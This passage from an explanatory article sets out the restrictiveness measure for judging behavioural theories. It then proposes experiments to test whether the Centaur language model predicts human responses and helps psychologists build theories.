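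A theory can also achieve high completeness just by being flexible. Fudenberg and Liang, with Wayne Gao, therefore added restrictiveness, a measure of how much a theory rules out. To calculate it, a researcher generates many hypothetical patterns of behaviour at random, fits the theory to each, and divides the average remaining error by the average error of guessing. A theory that can fit anything has a restrictiveness of 0, and one that does no better than guessing on random patterns has a restrictiveness of 1.

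For example, suppose the hypothetical outcomes at the five inputs vary independently around 2, and guessing means always predicting 2. A straight line has two adjustable coefficients, so it removes two fifths of the squared error on average. Its restrictiveness is therefore 0.6. The quartic fits every pattern exactly, so its restrictiveness is 0. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang applied the measure to economic models and found that some with only a few parameters were very flexible.

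The result depends on which hypothetical patterns the researcher allows. Evans and colleagues raised this as one of their objections to an earlier measure of flexibility. Researchers can reduce the problem by agreeing on the patterns before they compare theories. A theory that is both complete and restrictive captures most of what is predictable about people and excludes most of the ways they might have behaved. Training Llama on whatever people happen to do gives high completeness but probably very low restrictiveness.

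### What would settle the dispute

The easiest question to answer is whether Centaur responds to changes in an experiment as people do. Researchers would choose some manipulations with well-known effects and some untried ones, and record Centaur's responses before collecting any human data. Centaur should generate whole sessions by itself, and researchers should compare the sizes of the effects in Centaur and in people. Orr and colleagues point out that many of the original experiments used pictures or timed responses, while Centaur received only text. People should therefore do the text version too, since any mismatch might otherwise come from converting the experiment to text.

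Testing whether Centaur helps to build theories needs a different experiment. Several teams could try to improve the best existing theory of the same tasks, some using Centaur to find the theory's predictable errors and others working without it, perhaps with a method like GeCCo. An independent group would then measure the completeness and restrictiveness of the resulting theories on new participants and under changed conditions. If the teams with Centaur did better, Binz and colleagues would be right that prediction helps to build theories, even if Bowers is right that Centaur itself explains nothing.

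Neither experiment would show whether Centaur reaches its answers the way people do. Binz and colleagues suggest examining its internal representations for hypotheses about how people process information. Each hypothesis would have to predict something that people's recorded choices do not already reveal, such as which kinds of distraction should disrupt a decision. Psychologists would then have to test that prediction on people.
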